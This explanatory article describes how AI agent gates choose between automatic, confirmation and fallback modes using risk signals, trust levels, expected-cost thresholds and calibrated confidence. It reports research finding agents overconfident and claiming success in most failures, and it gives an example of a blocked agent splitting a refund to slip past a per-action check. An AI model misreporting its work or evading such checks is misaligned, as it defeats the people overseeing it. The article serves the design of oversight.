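# How trust levels and risk signals decide what AI agents may do on their own

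## The three modes of operation and what selects between them

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages, changing database records or moving money. Whoever runs an agent has to decide which actions it may take by itself, which must wait for a person, and when it should do less. Some organisations decide this once, with a fixed list, while others build software that decides for each action, using measurements of the action, the agent and the circumstances. The *gate* is the part of a system that makes this decision before an action takes effect.

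Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and notes that even leading developers stress different things. OpenAI defines agents by results, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether the model directs its own steps. The broader definition above follows *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) and is enough for deciding what an agent may do on its own.

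A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs *tools*, which are functions that the software around the model can run. The model writes a *tool call*, a short structured message with the tool's name and input values, and the software then runs the function and returns the result. The gate sits after the model writes the call and before the software runs the function, when nothing has happened yet in the outside world.

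### One refund through a gate

Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, sells a gate of this kind, and its *Policy Overview* uses a refund as an example. A customer-service agent proposes to call a refund tool for order 12345, with an amount of $450. The call first goes to a gateway outside the agent's own code. The gateway collects the facts that the rules refer to: the user making the request (named "refund-agent"), the tool, and the values in the call. One rule permits this user to make refunds of less than $500, so the refund goes ahead and the system logs the decision. If no rule had permitted the call, the gateway would have refused it. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rules that permit it. Operators can also run the rules in a logging-only setting before enforcing them, to see what they would block.

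The facts the gateway collected are simple *risk signals*. A risk signal is anything measured about an action, agent or situation that bears on how likely or how bad a harm would be. A gate that uses only simple signals is predictable but takes little into account. The example rule compares the refund amount with a limit but ignores the order number, so it would allow a $450 refund on a $30 order. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns of this kind of error, in which an agent offers a refund it should not. According to AWS, its rules also cannot yet compare dates, so a shop with a thirty-day return window would have to check the date somewhere else.

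AWS's example has two outcomes, allow and deny. A fuller gate chooses among three modes:

- In *automatic mode* the action runs without a person approving it first, as the $450 refund did.
- In *confirmation mode* the action waits until a person approves it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* puts large refunds, along with cancelled orders and payments, among the actions that should bring in a person until developers have more confidence in the agent. A shop might send every refund of $500 or more to a supervisor.
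- In *fallback mode* the agent runs in a restricted way, with fewer tools, a weaker model, manual approvals only, or a safe stop. If the shop's refund log stopped recording, the gate might withdraw the refund tool and leave the agent to look up orders. Engineers of aircraft and vehicles have long designed restricted modes of this sort.

A *trigger* is a condition that moves an action or an agent from one mode to another. The shop in these examples has two triggers, the $500 threshold and the failed log.

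### Blocked, with a reason

Many deployed agents have a fourth outcome, in which the gate blocks the action and returns it to the agent with an explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one version, used in the programming agent Claude Code. In auto mode, a separate AI model, the *reviewer model*, approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of a person. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the refusal, and nobody has to step in. If the reviewer model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no user interface, the software ends the process instead.

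By August 2026, this arrangement was the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a similar feature. It reports that when an action is blocked, the agent can usually use the explanation to continue with a narrower action or a different tool.

Explaining a refusal can show an agent how to get around it. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a $620 refund and the gate returns it, explaining that refunds must stay under $500. The agent could pass the case to a supervisor. It could also propose two refunds of $310, and a gate that looks at one action at a time would let both through. Anthropic's instruction not to get around a block is meant to prevent this, but the agent might not follow it. Counting denials would not help either, because there has been only one.

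### What a gate can grade

A gate has to check more than the proposed action to catch the split refund. Gates grade three separate things.

Assessments usually start with the individual action. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs, and how much money is at stake.

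A gate can also grade an agent on its record. A *trust level* is a standing grade, given to an agent or to one of its skills, that sets what it may do without approval. A shop might give a higher limit to an agent that has made thousands of correct refunds than to one it installed last week.

The choice of mode also depends on whether monitoring works and whether a reviewer is available. After repeated denials, for example, Claude Code asks the user a question if it has a way to reach one and shuts down if it doesn't. A gate that relies on stopping the agent safely also needs a working stop control, and not every product documents one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of them. Four others had no documented way to do so, even though they run autonomously.

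A good grade on one of the three does not make up for a bad grade on another. A thousand correct $40 refunds do not make a mistaken $4,000 refund easier to recover, and if the log has failed, the shop may never learn of the mistake. Some designs therefore include *mandatory conditions*, checks that must pass before an action may run, regardless of the other signals. The overriding "forbid" rules in AWS's system work this way.

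### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Human and machine reviewers make two kinds of mistake, which can be described by three rates. For example, a reviewer checking 1,000 proposed refunds, of which 20 are harmful and 980 harmless, might stop 17 of the harmful ones and 49 of the harmless ones.

- The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops: 17 of 20, or 85%.
- The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer lets through: 3 of 20, or 15%. It always equals one minus the catch rate.
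- The *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops: 49 of 980, or 5%.

Anthropic reports the last two under their statistical names, false-negative rate and false-positive rate. Neither means much without the other, since a reviewer that stopped everything would have a perfect catch rate. Even when the false-block rate is low, most stops can be mistaken. In the example, 49 of the reviewer's 66 stops (about three in four) were mistaken because harmful refunds were rare.

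Published figures often measure something other than catch rates or false-block rates. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once, and that some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The first figure counts chats, and the second counts actions, harmful and harmless together. They show only that users face fewer interruptions.

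### Levels of automation

Engineers graded how work is divided between people and machines long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, which is confirmation mode. At the sixth, the computer announces the action in time for the person to stop it. At the highest, the computer does the whole job and also determines whether to tell anyone.

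A system can automate one part of a job and not another, which a single scale can't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The refund agent might look up the order and assess the claim without help, recommend a refund, and leave the payment to a person.

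For agents built on language models the best-known scale is that of Feng and colleagues, who define five levels by the role that is left to the user:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or faces a consequential action.
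5. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

They illustrate all five with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. In their view, the developer designs an agent's autonomy, and it does not simply follow from how capable the agent is.

Staufer and colleagues applied these levels to real products and found that most agents covered more than one. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4 and asked for approval at steps such as checkout. Perplexity's browser agent Comet operated at levels 4 and 5 and proceeded without such approvals. The researchers based these ratings on public documentation and did not test the agents' behaviour. A product that spans three levels needs a way to determine which one applies at a given moment, which the scale does not provide.

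Scales of this kind describe the levels but don't specify what evidence should move an agent between them. Parasuraman and colleagues did offer a basis for deciding what to automate and how far, but a designer makes that decision in advance. Research on adaptive automation comes closer to specifying what should prompt a change during operation. O'Hara and Higgins, in a research letter for the US nuclear regulator, define adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor task performance or high operator workload. These triggers respond more to a human operator in difficulty than to a risky action by the machine.

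Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval, but they sketch a test for assigning its level. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator adds the kind of help an approver would give, then a consultant's, and so on until the agent succeeds. The test measures how much help an agent needs but not how much damage its failures do, so an agent could clear a 90% threshold and still do serious damage on the remaining tasks.

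### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from ExxonMobil, is meant to supply the missing decision procedure. It uses two scales, one for what an agent can technically do and one for what the organisation permits.

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
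| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Run a single bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define | Carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
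| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run whole operations | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

The assessment begins with capability, which sets a ceiling, so an agent at C4 may receive at most A4. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the actions, and who is accountable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

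The ceiling is open to dispute. Feng and colleagues argue that a weak agent can safely have a lot of autonomy if its task is narrow enough, such as an agent that can only use a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background. The table would limit a very simple system to A1, although Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope. A permission level also doesn't determine the mode of every action. At A3, an action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or have some other safeguard, so a gate still has to sort out which of an A3 agent's actions must wait for approval.

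Two systems in use at ExxonMobil illustrate the procedure. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability C4 but run it at A3, because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other systems that depend on the data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, where it only advises, because there is no independent record to check its conclusions against and a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well. The company can later change the permission for either system without reassessing its capability.

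These are the developers' own accounts of two decisions, with no error rates or comparison with what would have happened at a higher level. The central step, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, relies on a questionnaire the company already had, and other organisations are to use their own. Zheng and colleagues expect the data system to move between A2 and A3 as its means of reversing mistakes improve and confidence in it grows, but they do not say how much confidence is enough or how to measure it.

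## When to act, ask or hold back

Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what must be given up to avoid it. ExxonMobil's reviewers decide this with a questionnaire. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a rule that software can apply. The software assigns each outcome a loss, a number for how bad it is, and selects the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over many similar cases.

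### The expected-cost rule

Suppose the shop's agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice, but the invoice gives a new bank account, which may belong to a fraudster. The decision depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is harmful.
- L is the loss if it is.
- c is the cost of asking a person.
- r is that person's catch rate.
- d is the cost of holding back, such as a late fee and a delayed delivery.

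If the agent acts, the expected cost is pL. If it holds back, the cost is d. If it asks, the shop pays c for the person's time and still loses L when the payment is harmful and the person misses it. The person misses a harmful payment with probability 1 − r, so the expected cost of asking is c + p(1 − r)L.

Acting is cheaper than asking when pL is less than c + p(1 − r)L. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves prL < c. The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents on average, so a question is worth asking only if it prevents more than it costs. Solving for p gives the lower threshold:

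act when p < c / (rL)

Holding back is cheaper than asking when d is less than c + p(1 − r)L, which gives the upper threshold:

hold back when p > (d − c) / ((1 − r)L)

Between the two thresholds, the agent should ask. It acts in automatic mode and asks in confirmation mode. Holding back means either blocking the action or switching to a fallback mode, such as a safe stop.

The asking band exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which simplifies to r > c/d. If the reviewer's catch rate is below c/d, asking is never the best option, whatever the value of p. The agent should then act when p is below d/L and hold back when it is above.

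Suppose a fraudulent payment would cost the shop $10,000, asking an employee costs $2 of their time, and holding back costs $50. If the reviewer catches 90% of fraudulent payments, the agent should ask when the chance of fraud is between about 0.022% and 4.8%. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, a rate researchers have measured for human reviewers, the range narrows to between about 0.15% and 0.56%. The table gives the expected cost of each option.

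| Chance of harm | Act | Ask, r = 0.9 | Ask, r = 0.136 | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.00 | $2.10 | $2.86 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $10.00 | $3.00 | $10.64 | $50 |
| 0.3% | $30.00 | $5.00 | $27.92 | $50 |
| 1% | $100.00 | $12.00 | $88.40 | $50 |
| 10% | $1,000.00 | $102.00 | $866.00 | $50 |

A poor reviewer narrows the band of risk in which asking is the best choice, from both ends. At the low end, asking prevents too little loss to justify $2, so the agent may as well pay the invoice. At the high end, so much risk remains after an approval that holding back is cheaper. The two thresholds move toward 0.5%, the risk at which acting and holding back cost the same, and they meet there when the catch rate falls to 4%.

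Overestimating the reviewer is expensive. If the shop believes that its reviewer catches 90% of fraud, the agent will ask about a payment with a 3% chance of fraud, because asking has an expected cost of $32 and holding back costs $50. If the reviewer actually catches only 13.6%, asking has an expected cost of about $261, and holding back would have been better.

### Higher stakes and imperfect checks

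The rule also sets thresholds for L when p is fixed. If a payment has a 0.1% chance of fraud and the agent can ask the better reviewer, it should act if the possible loss is below about $2,200, ask if the loss is between that and $480,000, and hold back if it is higher. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that rely on stored information in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. In their example, an agent saved a shipping address sixty days ago. It can use the address unchecked to send printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. If the check is imperfect, then above some level of loss even a confirming answer isn't enough to justify acting, so the agent should decline without checking.

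They built a gate on this principle and tested it on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. The gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. By the study's measure, neither let a harmful action through, but the gate let only about 44% of the proposed actions proceed. These are the developers' own results. The gate also had figures for the cost and reliability of each check, which a real organisation would have to measure.

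Asking can also mean handing the work over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a 2026 paper, derives a threshold for when a junior agent should pass a task to a senior one. At the last step, the junior agent should hand over if its chance of success is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior agent's chance of success, γ is the penalty for handing over and L is the loss from failure. A junior agent with a 70% chance of success should therefore keep the task if the senior agent's chance is 65%.

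### What the simple rule leaves out

Real reviewers sometimes refuse harmless actions, but the rule assumes that they never do and that a refusal costs nothing beyond the cost of asking. If the reviewer refuses 5% of harmless payments and each mistake costs the shop $50, a question effectively costs about $4.50 instead of $2. For the better reviewer, the lower threshold then rises from 0.022% to about 0.05%, and the upper one falls from 4.8% to about 4.6%.

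The penalty for asking a question also varies. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates when a robot should ask after it has failed at a task and guessed the cause. If the penalty is one unit, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis is right at least 82% of the time. The threshold falls to 59% at three units and 24% at six, and at ten the robot should never ask. A fixed confidence threshold will therefore be wrong some of the time if the person who answers is sometimes busy.

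### Origins of the rule

The idea comes from pattern recognition, where a program assigns an input to a category, for example by deciding which letter a handwritten mark represents. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a program that may also decline to answer, which is to reject an input when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds a threshold. The threshold is d/L, where d is the loss from a rejection and L is the loss from an error. For the shop this is 0.5%, the same point at which the asking band closes, because Chow's rule doesn't include a reviewer.

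Asking a question became a third option in 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier that Horvitz's team had first trained on about 1,000 messages. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, then weighted these values by probability. On a graph, acting, asking and doing nothing each become a straight line, and the places where the highest line changes give two thresholds. Below the lower one LookOut did nothing, between them it asked, and above the upper one it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. (The order is reversed from the shop's because Horvitz's probability is the chance that the action is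 wanted.)

The thresholds could change with circumstances. Unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in something else, so the program should then need more confidence before it acts. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds by hand. Horvitz pointed out that thresholds set by hand still imply values for the outcomes. If each question costs $2 and the reviewer catches 90% of fraud, a shop that asks only when the chance of fraud exceeds 1% is acting as if a fraudulent payment would cost it just $222.

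Recent work applies the same reasoning to language models. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that the human's answer is always correct (r = 1), so the agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L, or 99.98% with the shop's figures. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a table of penalties to decide whether a robot should execute, question or refuse an instruction. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for questioning an unsafe one, 1 for questioning a clear one and 4 for refusing a clear one. If the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only when the chance that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%, and refuse it when that chance is below 40%.

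Derner tested the gate on written instructions using three small models. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 units, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and it executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. An operator who values the outcomes differently can change the penalty table without retuning the rest of the system.

### Where the probability comes from

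All of these rules need a value for p. If a shop has paid many new accounts, it can count how many turned out to be fraudulent. Many agent actions have no such record, so designers often use the model's own estimate.

The rule works less well when the estimate is wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when its probabilities are wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in their setting, a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the true chance of fraud is 1% but the agent estimates 0.01%, it pays the invoice at an expected cost of $100, when asking the better reviewer would have cut that to $12.

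Probability estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, an agent should succeed on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Researchers commonly measure this with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error is zero when the two match in every group.

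A useful confidence estimate has to be calibrated and also separate successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks could answer "35%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its answers to decide which tasks to check. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

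*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that good confidence scores for single steps don't guarantee a good estimate for the whole task. Suppose an agent gets each of two steps right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting both right is 81% if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do. An agent builds each step on its earlier output, so its errors tend to be linked, and multiplying the step probabilities can give the wrong answer.

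### Asking the agent how confident it is

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model for a number. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with three leading coding models of the time on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of each model wrote a patch, and another copy reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a second version, the researchers told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before estimating.

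| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The ordinary reviews were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points and hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones. Searching for bugs reduced the overconfidence and seemed to help Gemini and Claude tell the patches apart, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the search lowered confidence in good and bad patches by about the same amount. A standard statistical correction reduced that model's calibration error to 0.01, far lower than the bug search did, but this only rescales the confidence scores and can't reveal which patches are bad.

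In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found that newer models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Newer models were also better at telling their successes from their failures in simulated customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. They did not improve at this on a test of general research and file handling, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones.

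Small models are still much less reliable at predicting whether they will succeed. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two models with nine billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. An organisation that falls back to a smaller model to save money should therefore not keep the same confidence threshold.

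A gate needs its estimate before the action runs, often partway through a task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. At the end, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other signal they tracked exceeded 0.60. The researchers attribute this largely to agents changing direction. On one set of web-research questions, agents did so at least once in 87% of runs, so confidence in an early line of search did little to predict whether the final answer was right.

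Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the end to check confidence, then starting again if it is low. This suits research, where a wrong answer does no damage until somebody uses it, but starting again can't reverse a payment the agent made halfway through. The strong result for checking at the end may also not carry over to other kinds of work, since the coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were close to chance even when they could inspect the finished patch. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents working in simulated personal apps and found that, among agents that signal completion, the agent reported success in 75.8% of failures.

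### Better estimates or better decisions

A model may choose badly because it misjudges its chance of success or because it uses that estimate poorly. To separate the two causes, Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of small programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025). The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted contracts they should have declined. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet models, became more selective after a few failures and earned more.

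A second problem is that models differ in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it rather than escalate the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models information about a prediction's likely accuracy and recorded when each model escalated. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Two other models would have escalated more than half the time even with perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

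The two results are compatible, because Barkan and colleagues stated the payoffs and the baseline test in *Act or Escalate?* did not. Even so, stating the costs does not guarantee correct decisions. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as a question, the share of its decisions that were correct under the rule rose only from 62% to 64%. With extended reasoning also switched on, it reached 79%. Training the model to write out the cost calculation raised the share to almost 100%, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. When the prompt left it out, the model invented one and scored about 84%. A designer can avoid this weakness by having ordinary software compare the costs and using the model only to estimate p.

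Training can also improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model state its confidence at each step and rewarded it for how closely that confidence matched the outcome of the whole task. The basic reward is 1 − (s − y)², where s is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is q, the average reward is 1 − q(1 − q) − (s − q)², which is highest when s equals q, so exaggerating lowers the average reward. In a simulated household, training with variants of this reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. The model mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

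### Disagreement between repeated samples

Another way to estimate confidence is to run the same model several times on the same question and see how often the answers agree. This works without the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers don't expose. If nine of ten runs classify an invoice as genuine, the gate might treat that answer as 90% likely to be right.

Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that when the most frequent answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer look more certain. In the research tasks that Li and colleagues studied, measures based on eight complete runs usually did worse than asking for a confidence figure at the end. These measures also come too late for a gate, because all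 eight runs have to finish first.

Derner also found that the ten samples often all agreed, and a unanimous vote produces the same number for an obvious case as for a doubtful one. If past results show that unanimous votes are right 90% of the time and the robot needs 95% to execute, it will never execute anything. This happened with two of the six model configurations tested, where the robot never carried out a clear instruction when its gate relied on votes alone. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk fixed this but required eleven model calls per decision.

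### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns rough confidence scores into a guarantee about how often the right answer is among a set of candidates. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in KnowNo, an early system for deciding when a robot controlled by a language model should consult a person. In one example, a robot has to put "the bowl" in a microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter.

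For a guarantee of 90%, the basic procedure works as follows:

1. The developers collect 400 example situations and label the correct next step in each.
2. In each situation, the model proposes four possible steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each of the five.
3. The developers calculate an error score for each example, equal to one minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct step.
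4. They sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest and take the 361st, which is just over 90% of the way up. Suppose it is 0.7.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the robot picks up the plastic bowl. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence isn't calibrated. An overconfident model gives some correct steps very low scores, which pushes up the 361st error score and makes the robot keep more options. KnowNo also tightens the threshold slightly to allow for the chance that the 400 examples are unrepresentative.

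In the developers' own experiments, KnowNo reached the chosen success rate while asking for 10 to 24% less help than the alternatives. The guarantee for the finished task assumes that the person always gives the right answer, so it does not account for a catch rate below 100%. It also treats all mistakes alike because, as Derner notes, it concerns sets of answers and not how harmful the resulting actions are. A robot could meet a 90% target even if all its failures happened in situations where a mistake starts a fire.

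### When conditions change

The 361st score is informative only if new situations resemble the 400 examples. Formally, the old and new cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. If the robot moves to a kitchen with many similar bowls, the correct option may get a lower confidence than it did in the examples, and the robot would then discard it more than 10% of the time. The developers couldn't detect this from the calculation and would have to collect and label new examples.

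An agent's own actions can also break the assumption. What a robot sees at its third step depends on its first two, so the steps of a task are not independent draws from the same pool. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole sequence as one example and scored it by the lowest confidence given to a correct step. This restores the guarantee only for new tasks of the same kind.

Other forms of calibration have the same weakness. Derner cites a finding that corrections fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another. His own gate, fitted on household instructions and left unchanged, had significantly lower costs than the alternatives in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 in two new settings, a factory cell and a mobile robot. Its costs were never significantly higher. Fraud is harder because fraudsters change their tactics in response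 to the gate, so a shop that calibrated on last year's invoices may have fitted its gate to tricks that nobody uses any more.

### Rare and very large losses

Most studies of agents' confidence measure the chance that an agent fails at its task, but the rule depends on the chance that an action does harm. An agent may fail to find an invoice without harming anyone, or pay the right supplier but expose customers' bank details. The estimates must also be much more precise. The shop's agent should start asking at a 0.022% chance of fraud, but the models in these studies often misjudged their chance of success by tens of percentage points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores can help rank cases but are not probabilities until they are recalibrated. The same caution applies to weighted risk scores.

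The larger the possible loss, the harder it is to show that the agent can safely act without asking. If a mistaken payment could cost $10 million instead of $10,000, the agent should act without asking only when the chance of harm is below about one in 4.5 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the shop would need a record of roughly 13.5 million similar payments with no harmful ones. A shorter record is misleading because it will usually contain no disasters. If one payment in 10,000 is disastrous, there is about a 90% chance that the first thousand will all go well.

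Even with perfect estimates, minimising expected cost can be the wrong goal. A 10% chance of losing $10,000 and a 0.01% chance of losing $10 million both have an expected cost of $1,000, so this rule treats them the same. But a shop with $1 million in the bank could survive the first loss many times, while the second would bankrupt it. Economists give ruinous losses extra weight to account for this, but someone still has to choose the weight and estimate the tiny probability.

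Wang and colleagues add a separate limit to their gate. An action may proceed only if its expected loss is acceptable and the chance of a loss above a set size is below a fixed ceiling. This would distinguish the shop's two gambles if the ceiling for losses over $1 million were, say, one in a million. But the limit relies on the gate's own estimate of that chance, so an agent that has overlooked a danger will pass both tests.

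Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason: an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. They treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. A mandatory condition in a gate can impose such a constraint without any estimate of p. If the shop's payment system blocks every transfer above $10,000, and limits the daily total so that the agent can't split a large payment into small ones, these limits cap how much a mistaken estimate can cost the shop.

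## Combining risk signals into one decision

A gate usually checks more than the size of a payment. For the supplier's invoice, the shop might know that the supplier is on its approved list, that the bank account is new, that the agent is 95% confident the invoice is genuine, and that the payment log is working. The gate can add these signals up and compare the total with a threshold, so a good value on one can offset a bad value on another. Or it can require every signal to pass, so a single failure blocks the payment.

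NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide to network security from the US standards agency, describes two ways to combine signals into an access decision. In a zero-trust network, software evaluates each access request instead of trusting everyone already on the network. NIST calls the evaluation procedure a trust algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every criterion for that resource. A score-based algorithm multiplies the value from each data source by a weight, adds the results and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the system can refuse the request or reduce the user's privileges, for example by letting them read a file but not change it.

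According to NIST, scores that account for recent history adapt faster than rules that administrators edit by hand. For example, if a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly opens more than 100, the pattern may be a sign of theft even though no single request breaks a rule.

### Multiplying confidence by risk

Some companies now recommend scores for AI agents. MongoDB's *Build Trust in Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from the database company, rates the agent's confidence and the business risk of the action from 0 to 1 and combines them as follows:

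decision score = confidence × (1 − risk)

The agent acts alone at 0.70 or above and waits for approval between 0.40 and 0.69. Below 0.40 it stops and a person takes over. MongoDB works through a refund:

| Step | Confidence | Risk | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 | Act |
| Check eligibility | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Ask |
| Pay $500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.14 | Hand over |

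Multiplication limits how far confidence can offset risk. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed 1 − risk, and no action with a risk above 0.3 can run automatically. Within that limit, low risk can still make up for lower confidence, so an agent that is only 72% confident may act alone if the risk is 0.02.

The score also differs from an expected loss. An action with 30% confidence and no risk scores 0.30 and stops, even though a mistake would do no harm. The risk figure has to cover financial, compliance and security consequences, so a company that averages them could hide a serious security problem before it applies the formula. MongoDB gives no measurements of how well its cut-offs work.

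### The Runtime Assurance Contract

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that no total should authorise a consequential action. His alternative is the Runtime Assurance Contract, a formal policy for how evidence changes what an agent may do during a task. (*Assurance* is evidence that a system will behave acceptably under stated conditions.) The contract has six parts:

- The *autonomy boundary* classifies each proposed action as allowed, subject to review or denied.
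- *Component eligibility* determines whether a particular model or tool may do the task. The system checks it again after a retry, a switch to another component or a change of policy.
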